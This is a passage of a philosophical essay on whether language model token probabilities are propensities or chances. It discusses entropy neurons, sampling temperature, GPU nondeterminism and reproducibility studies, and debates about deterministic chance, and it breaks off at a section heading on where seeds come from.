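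Before the network turns its final list of numbers, $x$, into logits, it subtracts the list's average from every entry and divides by the standard deviation, a step called layer normalisation. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, the table of weights that holds every token's own list. Leaving out some learned constants, the logits are

$$z = W_U\,\frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{standard deviation of } x}$$

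The division allows indirect control of the probabilities. We can think of the list as an arrow. Suppose the unembedding matrix uses only one part of the arrow, of length 3, and not another part at right angles to it, of length 4, so that the whole arrow has length 5. Stretching the unused part to about 9.5 doubles the arrow's length to 10. The normalisation then divides everything by twice as much, so every logit halves. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of "mat" falls from 0.665 to 0.506, just as if the temperature had been raised from 1 to 2.

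*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that work this way. A neuron here is a single number inside the network that rises or falls with the text and has its own set of output weights. Gurnee and colleagues had already identified these "entropy neurons" in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of models. They had shown that raising these neurons changed the entropy more than raising other neurons did, but not how. Stolfo and colleagues found that in the smallest GPT-2, where the list has 768 entries, about a dozen of the 768 directions have almost no effect on the unembedding matrix's output. The entropy neurons add to the list almost entirely in those directions.

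They tested whether the effect came through the normalisation by setting one neuron at a time to its average value and measuring how much the model's predictions changed, first with the divisor free to change and then with it held constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons it made a large difference, and in some cases it removed most of the effect. The team found such neurons in five model families, in models with up to 7 billion weights. Changing these neurons altered the entropy a good deal but seldom changed which token was most probable.

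Stolfo and colleagues found that one neuron in the small GPT-2 model keeps the output distribution wider than it would otherwise be when text repeats. They took passages of 100 tokens and wrote each one out twice. During the second copy, the model can predict each token from the first copy, so the entropy drops. When the researchers stopped the neuron from rising above its average level in the first copy, the entropy fell by up to a further 70 percent. By widening the distribution, the neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but prevented very large errors on confidently wrong ones.

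Three components in earlier layers detect repetition, and disabling them together reduced the neuron's activation almost to its level on the first copy. So repetition in the prompt causally affects the width of the distribution through particular weights.

The 70 percent figure is for the most influential neuron, on artificial text where the entropy was already low. Limiting some of the other entropy neurons raised the entropy slightly. The models are small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones may control entropy differently. But in the models tested, changing one identifiable part of the network changed the probabilities while the prompt and settings stayed the same, as one would expect if the weights are the basis of the distribution.

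The same paper also describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. This moves the distribution towards or away from the general frequencies of tokens. One such neuron, in a model with 410 million weights, lowered the model's confidence by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. This surprised the researchers because it implies that the model would otherwise tend to predict common tokens more often than they occur.

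### Asking a model to flip a coin

A user can also specify a probability in the prompt, for example by asking the model to flip a fair coin. The probability that the model outputs "heads" still comes from the logits, and it needn't be one half.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) measured the probabilities models give to heads and tails without drawing any samples. The researchers gave each model 50 differently worded prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and compared the scores for the two outcomes. Every model leaned towards heads, some of them considerably. Next, the prompts stated that the coin was biased and gave the percentage of heads. The researchers compared the models' probabilities with the stated ones using the total variation distance, which for two outcomes is the gap between the two probabilities of heads. If the stated probability is 0.70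 and the model's is 0.85, the distance is 0.15. Larger models did not do substantially better than smaller ones.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found a related mismatch in models' outputs. Models can describe the distribution they are supposed to draw from, but they give strongly biased results when asked to flip a coin or roll a die. The paper also cites Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), who found that models asked for one fair flip, or for twenty, often exaggerated the biases people show when they make up coin flips.

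Twenty coin flips are repeated trials of the same disposition only if each is made in a separate run. The network then starts from the same prompt each time and computes the same probability for "heads". Within a single run, each flip becomes part of the text for the next one, so the network may well compute a different probability after three heads than after none.

*Flipping Against All Odds* proposes a remedy based on rejection sampling, a standard technique for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. An ordinary program first draws a 0 or a 1. The model receives this draw in its prompt, along with a description of the distribution the user wants, and accepts or rejects the draw. If the program draws 0 and 1 with equal probability and the user wants 1 in 70 percent of cases, the model should accept every 1 and accept a 0 with a probability of $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43.

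This doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because the model now has to output "accept" with the right probability. But its errors matter less. If it accepted 0s with a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.43, the final proportion of 1s would be 0.625 instead of 0.7, an error less than half as large as the one in the acceptance probability. The final proportion now depends much less on the network and more on the program that supplies the fair draws.

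A probability stated in the prompt therefore affects the probability of the output through the weights, as every other word in the prompt does. A model's correct description of a fair coin is poor evidence that its own flips will be fair.

Even perfectly trained weights would not fix the probability of each output, because it also depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a network, when prompted to flip a coin with a 70 percent chance of heads, gives heads a probability of exactly 0.7 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the same network would give heads a probability of 0.845. Only a fair coin would be unaffected, since two equal logits remain equal when divided by any temperature.

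### What has the propensity?

The effect of temperature raises the question of what sort of thing has a propensity, which philosophers of probability have argued about since Karl Popper introduced propensities in 1959. *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability* (Eagle 2004) retells one of Popper's examples. Someone makes a very long series of throws with a die biased to land on six a quarter of the time, but uses a fair die for one or two of the throws. The frequency of sixes in the series is very close to one quarter, yet the probability of a six on a throw of the fair die is surely one sixth. Popper concluded that a probability belongs to the conditions that generate an outcome, not to the series that contains it.

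The same thing could happen with a language model. If a service answers the cat prompt 99 times at temperature 0.5 and once at temperature 1, we should expect "mat" in about 86.5 percent of the runs, but its probability on the single run at temperature 1 is 0.665.

For Popper, the generating conditions are the whole experimental arrangement, which for a die includes the thrower and the surface the die lands on. Hugh Mellor, who developed a rival version in 1971, gives a larger role to the objects, whose propensities are stable and depend on their other properties. A coin's bias, for example, depends on how its mass is distributed, and a toss reveals that bias. (Eagle's formal statement of Mellor's view also mentions the set-up.) For a language model, Popper's view implies that the propensity belongs to the network, settings, sampler and source of noise together, while Mellor's suggests that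 it belongs to the network.

Theories of propensity also differ on what a propensity is a disposition to do. On a long-run theory, the set-up is disposed to produce "mat" in 66.5 percent of cases if someone repeats the trial endlessly. On a single-case theory, the set-up has a propensity to produce "mat" on this run, even if there is never another.

The single-case theory suits language models better, because many prompts are so specific that only one person ever enters them. If three people enter a prompt, the frequency of "mat" can be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, but not 0.665. A long-run theorist therefore has to appeal to an imaginary endless series, and Eagle points out that nothing guarantees the right frequency even there, since a fair coin could land heads forever. By the law of large numbers, this has probability zero, but relying on that would be circular, because the long-run theory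 is supposed to explain what probability is.

Mellor and some other single-case theorists add that a propensity strictly between 0 and 1 requires an indeterministic world. A pseudorandom sampler may not meet that condition. If it doesn't, the dispute about what has the propensity still matters, because something has to fix the computed probabilities even if they are not chances.

### One network, many settings

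Changing the settings has large effects, particularly over several tokens. The table assumes the same three logits at every step.

| Settings | mat | sofa | roof | Top token ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.1% |
| T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.7% |
| T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 4.4% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 24% |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

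The weights are the same in every row, so even together with the prompt they can't fix any one of these probabilities. Top-k sampling even reduces a positive probability to zero. On Popper's view, two sampling set-ups with the same network but different temperatures have different propensities.

This seems right, but it leaves out how closely the rows are related. Someone who had only watched the model at temperature 1 could calculate the logit gaps from the frequencies as $\ln(0.665/0.245)$ and $\ln(0.245/0.090)$, which are both about 1. From those gaps they could predict 0.867 for "mat" at temperature 0.5 without running the model again. If each arrangement had its own unrelated propensity, that prediction would succeed only by coincidence.

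A better proposal is that the weights ground a whole family of propensities, one for each combination of settings. For weights $w$, prompt $x$ and settings $s$, token $i$ has the probability

$$p_i(w, x, s)$$

The weights fix how the probability depends on $x$ and $s$, and a particular request supplies both. Many ordinary dispositions work like this. A loaded die favours one side more when it rolls slowly on felt than when it bounces hard off a table, and we still say that the load is in the die. Accepting the family doesn't require accepting an enormous number of separate properties, because the logits for a given prompt determine all of its members. This fits Anjum and Mumford's idea of a single disposition towards several outcomes.

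The proposal needs the same condition that excluded mere signs of a basis. The weights ground a probability only if changing them, with the prompt and settings the same, could change that probability. Suppose a programmer bans every token except "roof". The model will then output "roof" with a probability of 1, but so would any other model with "roof" in its vocabulary. The setting fixes that probability, so this network's weights don't ground a propensity of 1 to say "roof". Every row of the table meets the condition, though in the greedy row only a change big enough to give another token the highest logit would alter the probabilities.

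Whether the temperature belongs to the stimulus or to the basis then depends on which thing has the disposition. A programmer who downloads a network chooses a temperature for each request, so the temperature is part of the conditions under which the network responds. A company that sells a chatbot may instead set the temperature once and give users no way to change it. The chatbot then has that temperature between requests, just as it has its weights, so both belong to the basis of its disposition.

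Eagle objects that Popper's view gives a propensity too many bearers. If the whole arrangement has the propensity, it is hard to say where the arrangement stops. If a machine next to a coin could have crushed it before the toss, the outcome depended on the machine staying idle, but the machine doesn't seem to be a bearer of the coin's propensity. A language model likewise depends on a power supply, a cooling fan and a technician leaving it plugged in.

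For software, a fairly good test of whether something belongs to the set-up is whether it would change the proportions of finished runs that start with "mat", "sofa" and "roof". Changing the temperature alters these proportions, while a power cut just stops the run. Suppose another program cancels any run that starts with "roof" and tries again. This reduces the proportion for "roof" to zero and raises the other two, so the program counts as part of the set-up. That seems correct, since it has the same effect on the first token as top-k sampling with k = 2. The test is imperfect because an overheated chip might miscalculate instead of shutting down, which could also change the proportions, but such cases are unusual and engineers can usually identify them.

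Eagle has a different objection to Mellor, who holds that a chancy set-up displays its whole probability distribution in every trial, not just the outcome that occurs. Eagle doesn't see what this could mean for a coin, which only ever shows heads or tails. The idea is much easier to understand for a language model, because the forward pass produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary on every run, even if a prompt is run only once, and a programmer can read all of them.

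But this doesn't fully vindicate Mellor. The forward pass produces the same logits under greedy decoding, where every token has a probability of 0 or 1. The logits display the network's contribution to the distribution, but not the tokens' chances, if they have any, because those also depend on the settings and the sampler.

### Probabilities that run backwards

In 1985, Paul Humphreys published the best-known objection to identifying propensities with probabilities. Conditional probabilities can be reversed by calculation, but a tendency to produce something runs only from cause to effect. In one version, a source emits electrons towards a half-silvered mirror with a receiver behind it. An electron that passes through the mirror may have a propensity to reach the receiver, but its arrival there has no propensity to make it have passed through the mirror earlier.

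Tokens provide a simple example. Suppose users enter only two prompts, each half the time. After "The cat sat on the", "mat" has a probability of 0.665, and after "The dog slept on the" it has a probability of 0.2. If the output is "mat", Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the prompt was the one about the cat:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.665}{0.5 \times 0.665 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.77$$

This is a legitimate probability, and someone trying to guess the prompt could use it to bet. But it is not a tendency of the token "mat", because that token did not exist when the user typed the prompt.

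The calculation also needs the probability that a user enters each prompt, and nothing in the network fixes that. Eagle similarly observes that although a tossed coin has a propensity to land heads, it is unclear what propensity a coin has to be tossed. A network can compute a probability for the words "The cat sat on the" by scoring each word as a continuation of the words before it. But a person, not the sampler, produced those words, so in this case the computed probability is not the set-up's propensity to produce them.

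McCurdy's *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities* (1996) defends the dispositional view against the objection. As Eagle describes this kind of reply, the system in its initial state, before either event has happened, has a propensity for both to occur. In the example, the users and the model together have a propensity of 0.3325 to produce the cat prompt followed by "mat", and of 0.1 to produce the dog prompt followed by "mat". Dividing the first by their sum gives 0.77, so no token has to influence the past.

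This works, but it makes the bearer of the propensity much larger, since it now includes the people who choose the prompts. Eagle adds that if propensities are just chances for events to occur together, they do little more than redescribe the probabilities they were meant to explain. Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, reviews the main replies and concludes that single-case conditional propensities still can't be standard probabilities. However, Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, mentions an argument by Donald Gillies that the paradox does not force propensities to break the standard axioms.

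A more promising response is to deny that propensities are probabilities. Suárez (2011), in *Propensities and Pragmatism*, calls the claim that they are the "identity thesis". He traces the paradox to this thesis and rejects it. Suárez (2014), in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, instead treats propensities as properties of chancy objects that explain the probabilities. On this view, not every probability derived with the probability calculus needs a corresponding propensity.

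One problem is that someone then has to explain why the probabilities obey the axioms. Eagle raises this objection to propensity theories in general, because nothing guarantees that the values of a newly postulated physical property will be positive or add up to 1. The computed probabilities of a language model are guaranteed to do both, because exponentials are always positive and the softmax divides each one by their total. The weights can therefore help to explain why "mat" has a probability of 0.665 after the cat prompt. They also help to explain the figure of 0.77, but only when combined with facts about what users type, and no disposition of the network or the token has to correspond to that figure.

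## Is the output settled once the weights, the prompt and the seed are settled?

In principle, repeating a run with the same weights, prompt, sampling settings and seed should produce the same text. The weights and the prompt determine the logits, the settings determine how the logits are turned into probabilities, and a pseudorandom generator started from the same seed always produces the same numbers. In practice, repeated runs often produce different texts, even with greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers.

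### Why the same sum can have two results

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1008, which it rounds to 1010. The order of the additions changes the result, and neither result is exact. Real chips keep more digits, so their errors are far smaller, but a forward pass in a large model involves billions of additions.

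Some programs on a graphics chip, or GPU, add up results in whatever order the calculations finish, which is unpredictable. This is a common explanation for why the order of addition changes, but Horace He argues against it in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), because a typical forward pass uses none of these programs. If a GPU multiplies the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times, it gets exactly the same result every time.

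The number of requests that the server processes together, called the batch size, does change. A large batch contains enough sums for each GPU core to compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. In the example, one core alone gets 1000. If a second core adds the two 4s, the combined result is 1010. A user's logits can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service.

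Thinking Machines Lab demonstrates this by multiplying the same row of numbers by the same table twice, first with the row alone and then with it as the first of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differ by up to 1,669, in sums whose individual terms can be as large as a million.

The order can also depend on what the server did earlier, because servers often save their work on the beginning of a text and reuse it. Suppose the software processes tokens in blocks of 32, so a text of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If the server has already saved its work on the first 80 tokens and handles the other 48 separately, the 80 take three blocks and the 48 take two. Using five blocks instead of four groups the numbers differently, so the rounding can differ.

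### A thousand greedy answers to one prompt

These differences usually don't affect the text. If one token's logit is well above the others, an error in the last digits can't change which logit is largest. But if the top two are nearly tied, a tiny error can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then be very different.

To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 must have diverged from one another later, since no complete answer appeared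 more than 78 times.

The lab then replaced the kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU, with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, to combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel divides them evenly into as many pieces as will keep the cores busy, perhaps four pieces of 250. The new kernel always uses pieces of 256, with a shorter piece at the end for any remainder. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

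This is good evidence that the varying batches caused the different answers, since the weights, the prompt and the settings stayed the same. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, also list unpredictable GPU timing as a source of variation. Timing may matter on other systems, but no variation was left for it to explain here.

The greedy answers were "Queens" 99.2 percent of the time, and that percentage depends on how often the server processed the request in a batch that put "Queens" ahead. Similarly, in Jansen's example of aspirin, the percentage of cures only reflects how many people have the right receptors. The greedy answers are closer to that case than to a probabilistic disposition, although they look like one.

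Keeping the order fixed makes the software slower, because it can no longer split up the work to suit the size of the batch. In a speed test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with an improved kernel took 42.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source inference engine, that builds on the lab's kernels. The developers ran Qwen3-8B 50 times in each of several tests, which varied the batch size, mixed long and short prompts, or batched prompts taken from the same long text. The normal mode gave between 1 and 18 different outputs for a prompt, depending on the test, while the deterministic mode gave only one in every test.

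The deterministic mode was 34 percent slower on average with two of the three sets of attention kernels that LMSYS tested, and about 45 to 55 percent slower with the third. At the time, it supported only models that use all their weights for every token, and models spread over more than two GPUs needed further changes. But it wasn't limited to greedy decoding. Users could also supply a seed and get repeatable outputs at temperatures above 0.

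### The same seed above temperature 0

To reproduce a sampled run, the software also has to use the same random numbers at the same steps, and a fixed seed doesn't always ensure this. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of Ollama, a program for running models. If top-p sampling leaves only one candidate, Ollama selects it without drawing a random number. Another program with the same seed might draw one anyway, and from then on the two would use different numbers at every step.

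The toy generator from the earlier example produces 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875 from the seed 7. Suppose top-p leaves only "mat" at the second step, and the other three steps have the probabilities of the cat example at temperature 1. A program that draws a number at every step uses 0.6875 at the fourth step and outputs "sofa". A program that skips the second draw, because only one token is left, uses 0.5 at the fourth step and outputs "mat". The outputs differ even though the weights, the prompt, the seed and the probabilities at every step are the same.

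A program can calculate the noise for each step directly from the seed and the step's position in the text, so that the noise doesn't depend on how many numbers the program has already drawn. Rinberg and colleagues' sampling algorithms work this way. SGLang's deterministic mode also derives Gumbel noise from the seed by a fixed rule, in place of a standard sampling routine whose results can vary with the batch.

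Even if the noise is the same, the logits can still shift. Under Gumbel-max sampling, a tiny shift can change the chosen token when the two highest sums of logit and noise are nearly equal. Suppose rounding raises the logit of "mat" from 2 to 2.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises from 0.665 to 0.667, so about one seed in 450 now produces "mat" instead of another token. If every step had the same chance of changing, about two thirds of 500-token runs would differ in at least one token.

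Karvonen and colleagues measured how closely a seed determines the tokens in practice. Their method, Token-DiFR, is meant to help customers check that a provider is really running the model it advertises. The checker runs the provider's finished text through a trusted copy of the model and regenerates the Gumbel noise from the seed. For each position, the checker then works out which token the trusted copy would have picked after the same preceding text. If the provider's token is different, its score is the gap between the two totals:

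$$\delta = \left(\ell_{\text{trusted}} + T g_{\text{trusted}}\right) - \left(\ell_{\text{provider}} + T g_{\text{provider}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is a token's logit in the trusted copy, $g$ is its Gumbel noise and $T$ is the temperature. In the earlier Gumbel example at temperature 1, "sofa" had a total of 3.25 and "mat" had 2.37. If the provider reported "mat", the gap of 0.88 would probably be too large for rounding errors to explain. At temperature 0.5, "mat" leads by only 0.06, so if the provider reported "sofa", a small difference between the two computers might explain it.

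The team tested three models on 2,000 prompts at temperature 1, with up to 512 tokens per answer. The table shows the proportion of tokens that matched the trusted copy's choice.

| What differed from the trusted copy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Type of GPU | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Inference software | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Temperature (1.1 instead of 1) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
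| Weights rounded to 4 bits each | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Seed | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The figure in the first row is rounded, and even there the match wasn't perfect. The provider had generated the text one token at a time, whereas the checker processed it all in a single pass, which can change the order of the additions. Where the tokens differed, usually only two or three were possible.

These figures are for single tokens that follow identical text, so they make whole runs seem easier to reproduce than they are. When a run is repeated, one mismatch changes the text that all later tokens depend on. If each token independently had a 99 percent chance of matching, fewer than 1 percent of 500-token runs would match completely. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2 percent of the tokens in their experiments were "branching points", where numerical errors left more than one token possible.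 They also sent requests with fixed seeds to OpenAI's API and found, across thousands of answers, occasional divergences concentrated at a few positions.

About 80 percent of tokens still matched with the wrong seed because two independent draws often agree by chance. Both produce token $i$ with probability $p_i^2$, so they agree with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. In the cat example, this is $0.665^2 + 0.245^2 + 0.090^2$, or about 0.51. If one token has a probability of 0.99, as in the middle of a long word, it's about 0.98. The seed makes a difference mainly at steps where several tokens are reasonably probable.

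Changing the seed altered more tokens than rounding the weights to 4 bits did. A network with unrelated weights would produce completely different text, so this result doesn't show that the seed matters more than the weights in general. Unlike rounding, which changes the computed probabilities, changing the seed leaves the next token's probabilities exactly as they were, yet it can still have a large effect on which token appears.

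### Is the load on the server a cause?

The weights, prompt, seed and decoding settings together nearly fix the output. When engineers also kept the hardware and software the same and prevented the batch from changing the order in which numbers were added, every repetition they tested gave the same output. These tests can't rule out rare hardware errors, but they suggest that a full enough description of the machine's state does fix the output.

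On an ordinary server, this description has to include the load, meaning the other requests the server is handling. When an answer contains "New York City" instead of "Queens", there is a good case that the load is one of the causes, because the weights, the prompt and the settings were the same in every run, and the token would have been different in a different batch. Even if we count the noise as part of the stimulus, the weights and the stimulus are not quite sufficient for the token, and the surefire clause of the 1982 definition requires them to be.

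Server load would be a poor explanation of the answer, though. It can only change which token is chosen when the network scores the candidates almost equally, and there is no reason to expect heavier load to make "New York City" more likely. The same batch size could shift the choice in either direction in the next sentence.

A background condition, such as the power supply, is something that every run needs but that doesn't affect which token comes out. The load was a background condition for the first 102 tokens of the Feynman answers, because those tokens were the same in every batch. With the new kernels, it was a background condition for all 1,000 tokens. Engineers can therefore turn the load from a cause of some tokens into a background condition without changing any weights.

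It's harder to classify the server's load as interference, like a gust of wind that stops a struck match from lighting. Interference suggests that the model would have given a particular answer if nothing had disturbed it. That could be the answer it would give with exact arithmetic, but no real run uses exact arithmetic. Even a request that the server handles alone has rounding errors. The new kernels have them too, and only ensure that they are the same every time. When two tokens are nearly tied, a busy server might pick the one that exact arithmetic would pick, while an idle server picks the other.

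The case for interference is stronger in mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only some parts of the network, called experts. Karvonen and colleagues note that the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch, partly because capacity is limited. If other users' tokens fill an expert that would otherwise have processed a request, they do displace part of that request's normal calculation.

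Whether the load counts as part of the input depends on whether we attribute the disposition to the whole server or to the model. The server's input is the entire batch of requests, and it responds to exactly the same batch in the same way each time. If we instead ask how the model responds to one person's prompt, the other requests are outside circumstances that this person can neither see nor control. So, as Thinking Machines Lab points out, the server can be deterministic even though its answers vary unpredictably from a user's point of view.

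The load has much less effect on the probabilities that the weights were supposed to fix. A change in rounding that raised the logit of "mat" by 0.01 would raise its computed probability by only about 0.002. The weights, prompt and settings therefore fix the computed probability only to within a narrow range around 0.665. The weights can still be the basis of the distribution, just as a glass's microstructure can be the basis of its fragility even though slight changes in temperature affect how hard a blow it takes to break it.

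## Is there any chance in an output that a deterministic generator selected?

Apart from small numerical differences between runs, the weights, prompt, settings and seed determine which token comes out. With seed 7, the toy generator's first number is 0.375, so the sampler picks "mat" after "The cat sat on the". The software still computes a probability of 0.245 for "sofa" on that run. But given everything in the machine's memory, "sofa" seems to have a chance of 0 and "mat" a chance of 1.

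Philosophers ask the same question about coins. The way a coin is tossed may fully determine how it lands, yet people say that heads has a chance of one half. Incompatibilists hold that every chance in a deterministic world is 0 or 1, while compatibilists hold that some lie in between.

### The case against chance

Schaffer, in *Deterministic Chance?* (2007), defends incompatibilism. He argues that nothing deserves the name "chance" unless it has the right connections to possibility, rational belief and the laws of nature, among other things. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, sets out his arguments before replying to them. The one about possibility goes like this when we apply it to the seed 7:

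1. Suppose that "sofa" has a chance of 0.245 when the seed is already in memory.
2. Whatever has a chance above 0 happens in some possible world with the same laws and the same history up to now.
3. If the laws are deterministic, every world with those laws and that history continues in the same way, with "mat".
4. So "sofa" has a chance of 0, which contradicts the first step.

The argument about belief uses a rule that David Lewis called the Principal Principle. Roughly, if you know that an outcome has a chance of 0.245, you should be 24.5 percent confident in it, unless you have information that bears on the outcome other than through its chance. Lewis thought that knowledge of the past and the laws of nature never counted as such information. In a deterministic world, someone who knew all of the past and the laws could work out whether the outcome would happen and should be certain of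 the answer, so the chance would have to be 0 or 1.

Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets for 24.5 cents that pay a dollar if the next token is "sofa". A customer who knows only the weights, prompt and settings has no reason to think this price too high or too low. Another customer has read the seed from the computer's memory. She knows that seed 2 will produce "sofa" and seed 7 won't, so she buys as many tickets as she can when the seed is 2 and none when it is 7. Her advantage comes from knowing a fact about the machine that was already true when she placed the bet.

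On the orthodox interpretation of quantum theory, nobody could beat odds based on a radium atom's half-life, however much they knew about the atom and its past. By contrast, if 0.245 is a chance, people can beat it by looking at what is already there.

### Chances at different levels

Glynn replies with an example from genetics. A gardener crosses two pea plants, each carrying one gene for round peas, one for wrinkled, one for yellow and one for green. Round and yellow are dominant, so by Mendel's laws the offspring has a $3/4 \times 1/4 = 0.1875$ chance of having round, green peas. If physics is deterministic, the chance of that same outcome is 0 or 1, given the exact arrangement of particles at the moment of the cross.

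Glynn accepts both numbers. Everyone agrees that the chance of an event can vary over time, and he adds that it can also vary with the level of description. On his view, the laws of a level, together with history, determine the chance at that level. Schaffer's principle about possibility should therefore require only that the outcome is compatible with that history and those laws. Mendel's laws, for example, don't rule out round, green peas.

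He also argues that Schaffer's version of the principle has a strange consequence. Suppose that physics is very slightly indeterministic, and that a certain plant could fail to have round, green peas only through an extremely unlikely quantum event. Schaffer's principle then permits the Mendelian chance of 0.8125 for that failure. Without that quantum possibility, the chance has to drop to 0. Similarly, a stray particle could flip a bit and make the machine output "sofa" with the seed 7, but it would be odd if "sofa" could have a chance of 0.245 only because of stray particles.

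Glynn concedes that the customer who has read the seed may be right to follow the chance of 0 or 1, since he thinks it plausible that someone who knows all the laws and all of history should do so. But he denies that this refutes the higher-level chance, because her information bears on the token in ways other than through that chance. In his view, the Principal Principle tells people to follow a level's chances when they know only history and the laws of that level.

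Schaffer regards such numbers as "epistemic" chances, which are well grounded in science but useful only to people who lack information. Lyon (2011), in *Deterministic probability*, argues that they are neither chances nor degrees of belief but a third kind of probability, which gives information about what would happen in other circumstances. Bradley (2017), in *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?*, wonders whether the dispute is merely verbal. Whatever the numbers are called, the bookmaker can use them to set odds as long as no customer knows the seed.

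The levels are easier to identify in software than in biology. The higher level consists of the text, the weights and the settings, and the lower level is the generator's state. But the higher level needs an extra assumption. Glynn gets from particles to Mendel's ratios by assuming that every microscopic arrangement that fits the general description is equally likely. The corresponding assumption for a language model is that every seed is equally likely, which a programmer can make false by choosing the seed.

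### Open at one level and closed at another

List and Pivato defend higher-level chance with a formal model in *Emergent Chance* (2015), and they describe the construction it depends on in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015). The construction assigns each exact state of a system to a coarser state. Many exact states can share one coarse state, so a single coarse history can have several continuations even when every exact state has only one successor.

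Suppose that the probabilities of the three tokens stay the same from one step to the next. Eleven of the toy generator's sixteen states then give "mat". Eight of these lead to another "mat" and three lead to "sofa". Someone who can see only the tokens therefore can't tell which will follow a first "mat", even though the generator's state already determines it.

List and Pivato claim that this openness doesn't reduce to somebody's ignorance. Not knowing which tokens have come out so far is ignorance about the higher level, but someone who knows them all has no such ignorance, even when those tokens leave the next one open.

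However, the toy generator also shows a weakness in this defence. "Roof" can only follow "sofa", so none of the eleven "mat" states leads to it, and "roof" is always followed by "sofa". The tokens that can come next, and their proportions, therefore don't match the softmax probabilities. Such patterns are much harder to detect in real generators, but a long enough text still narrows down the seed. In the cat example, each token carries 1.20 bits of information on average, so about 27 such tokens are usually enough to identify one value of a 32-bit seed. After that, only one continuation is possible. As Bradley explains, List and Pivato call a system deterministic when its history allows just one continuation, so by their definition the output would then be deterministic even at the level of tokens.

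Glynn's version may avoid this problem, because his higher-level laws are simple statistical generalisations, and a table that matches billions of texts with their only possible continuations hardly counts as one.

### What a model can say

Eagle (2011), also in a paper called *Deterministic Chance*, starts from ordinary language, in which it sounds contradictory to say that a coin can land heads but has no chance of doing so. He proposes that an outcome has a chance above 0 exactly when it can happen, and then looks at what "can" means.

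His example comes from Lewis. An English speaker who has never studied Finnish can speak it given how his larynx is built, though a dog can't. He can't speak it given his education. Both statements about him are true because they are relative to different facts. Similarly, the model can output "sofa" given its weights and the prompt, but not given its weights, the prompt and the seed. If "has a chance" works like "can", then "sofa" has some chance in an ordinary conversation and none in a conversation about the contents of the machine's memory.

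Eagle denies that this makes chance subjective. Once it is clear which facts a speaker is holding fixed, whether those facts rule out "sofa" is an objective matter. But his principle doesn't explain where the number 0.245 comes from, because it only distinguishes chances of 0 and 1 from those in between.

One might object that the fuller set of facts gives the real answer, because it is hard to go back to saying that "sofa" had a chance after somebody has mentioned the seed. Eagle quotes Lewis's reply that a change of topic can be hard to reverse without being a step towards the truth.

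Eagle himself later raised a more serious problem for compatibilists. In *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness* (Eagle, 2019), he argues that if an outcome has a chance strictly between 0 and 1, whether it will happen can't already be settled. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws seem to settle everything that will happen, and if they do, no outcome has such a chance. The argument doesn't use the word "possible", so neither side can win the dispute by choosing a convenient meaning for that word.

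Describing the machine at a higher level doesn't obviously introduce chance. As Eagle points out, a settled outcome stays settled even when a less detailed description hides that fact. The seed is still in memory even if we describe the machine without mentioning it.

He thinks most compatibilists should reply that the past and the laws don't settle the future, because the laws aren't settled yet either. This fits Lewis's account, on which the laws depend on the future as well as the past. But it is hard to believe about a generator. The instruction to multiply by 5 and add 3 is in memory next to the seed, and nobody thinks it depends on future outputs. A compatibilist would have to say that "sofa" still has a chance because the physical laws governing the chip aren't settled. So the incompatibilists have the stronger argument once the seed is in memory. Before then, which side has the stronger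 argument depends on where the seed comes from.

### Where seeds come from

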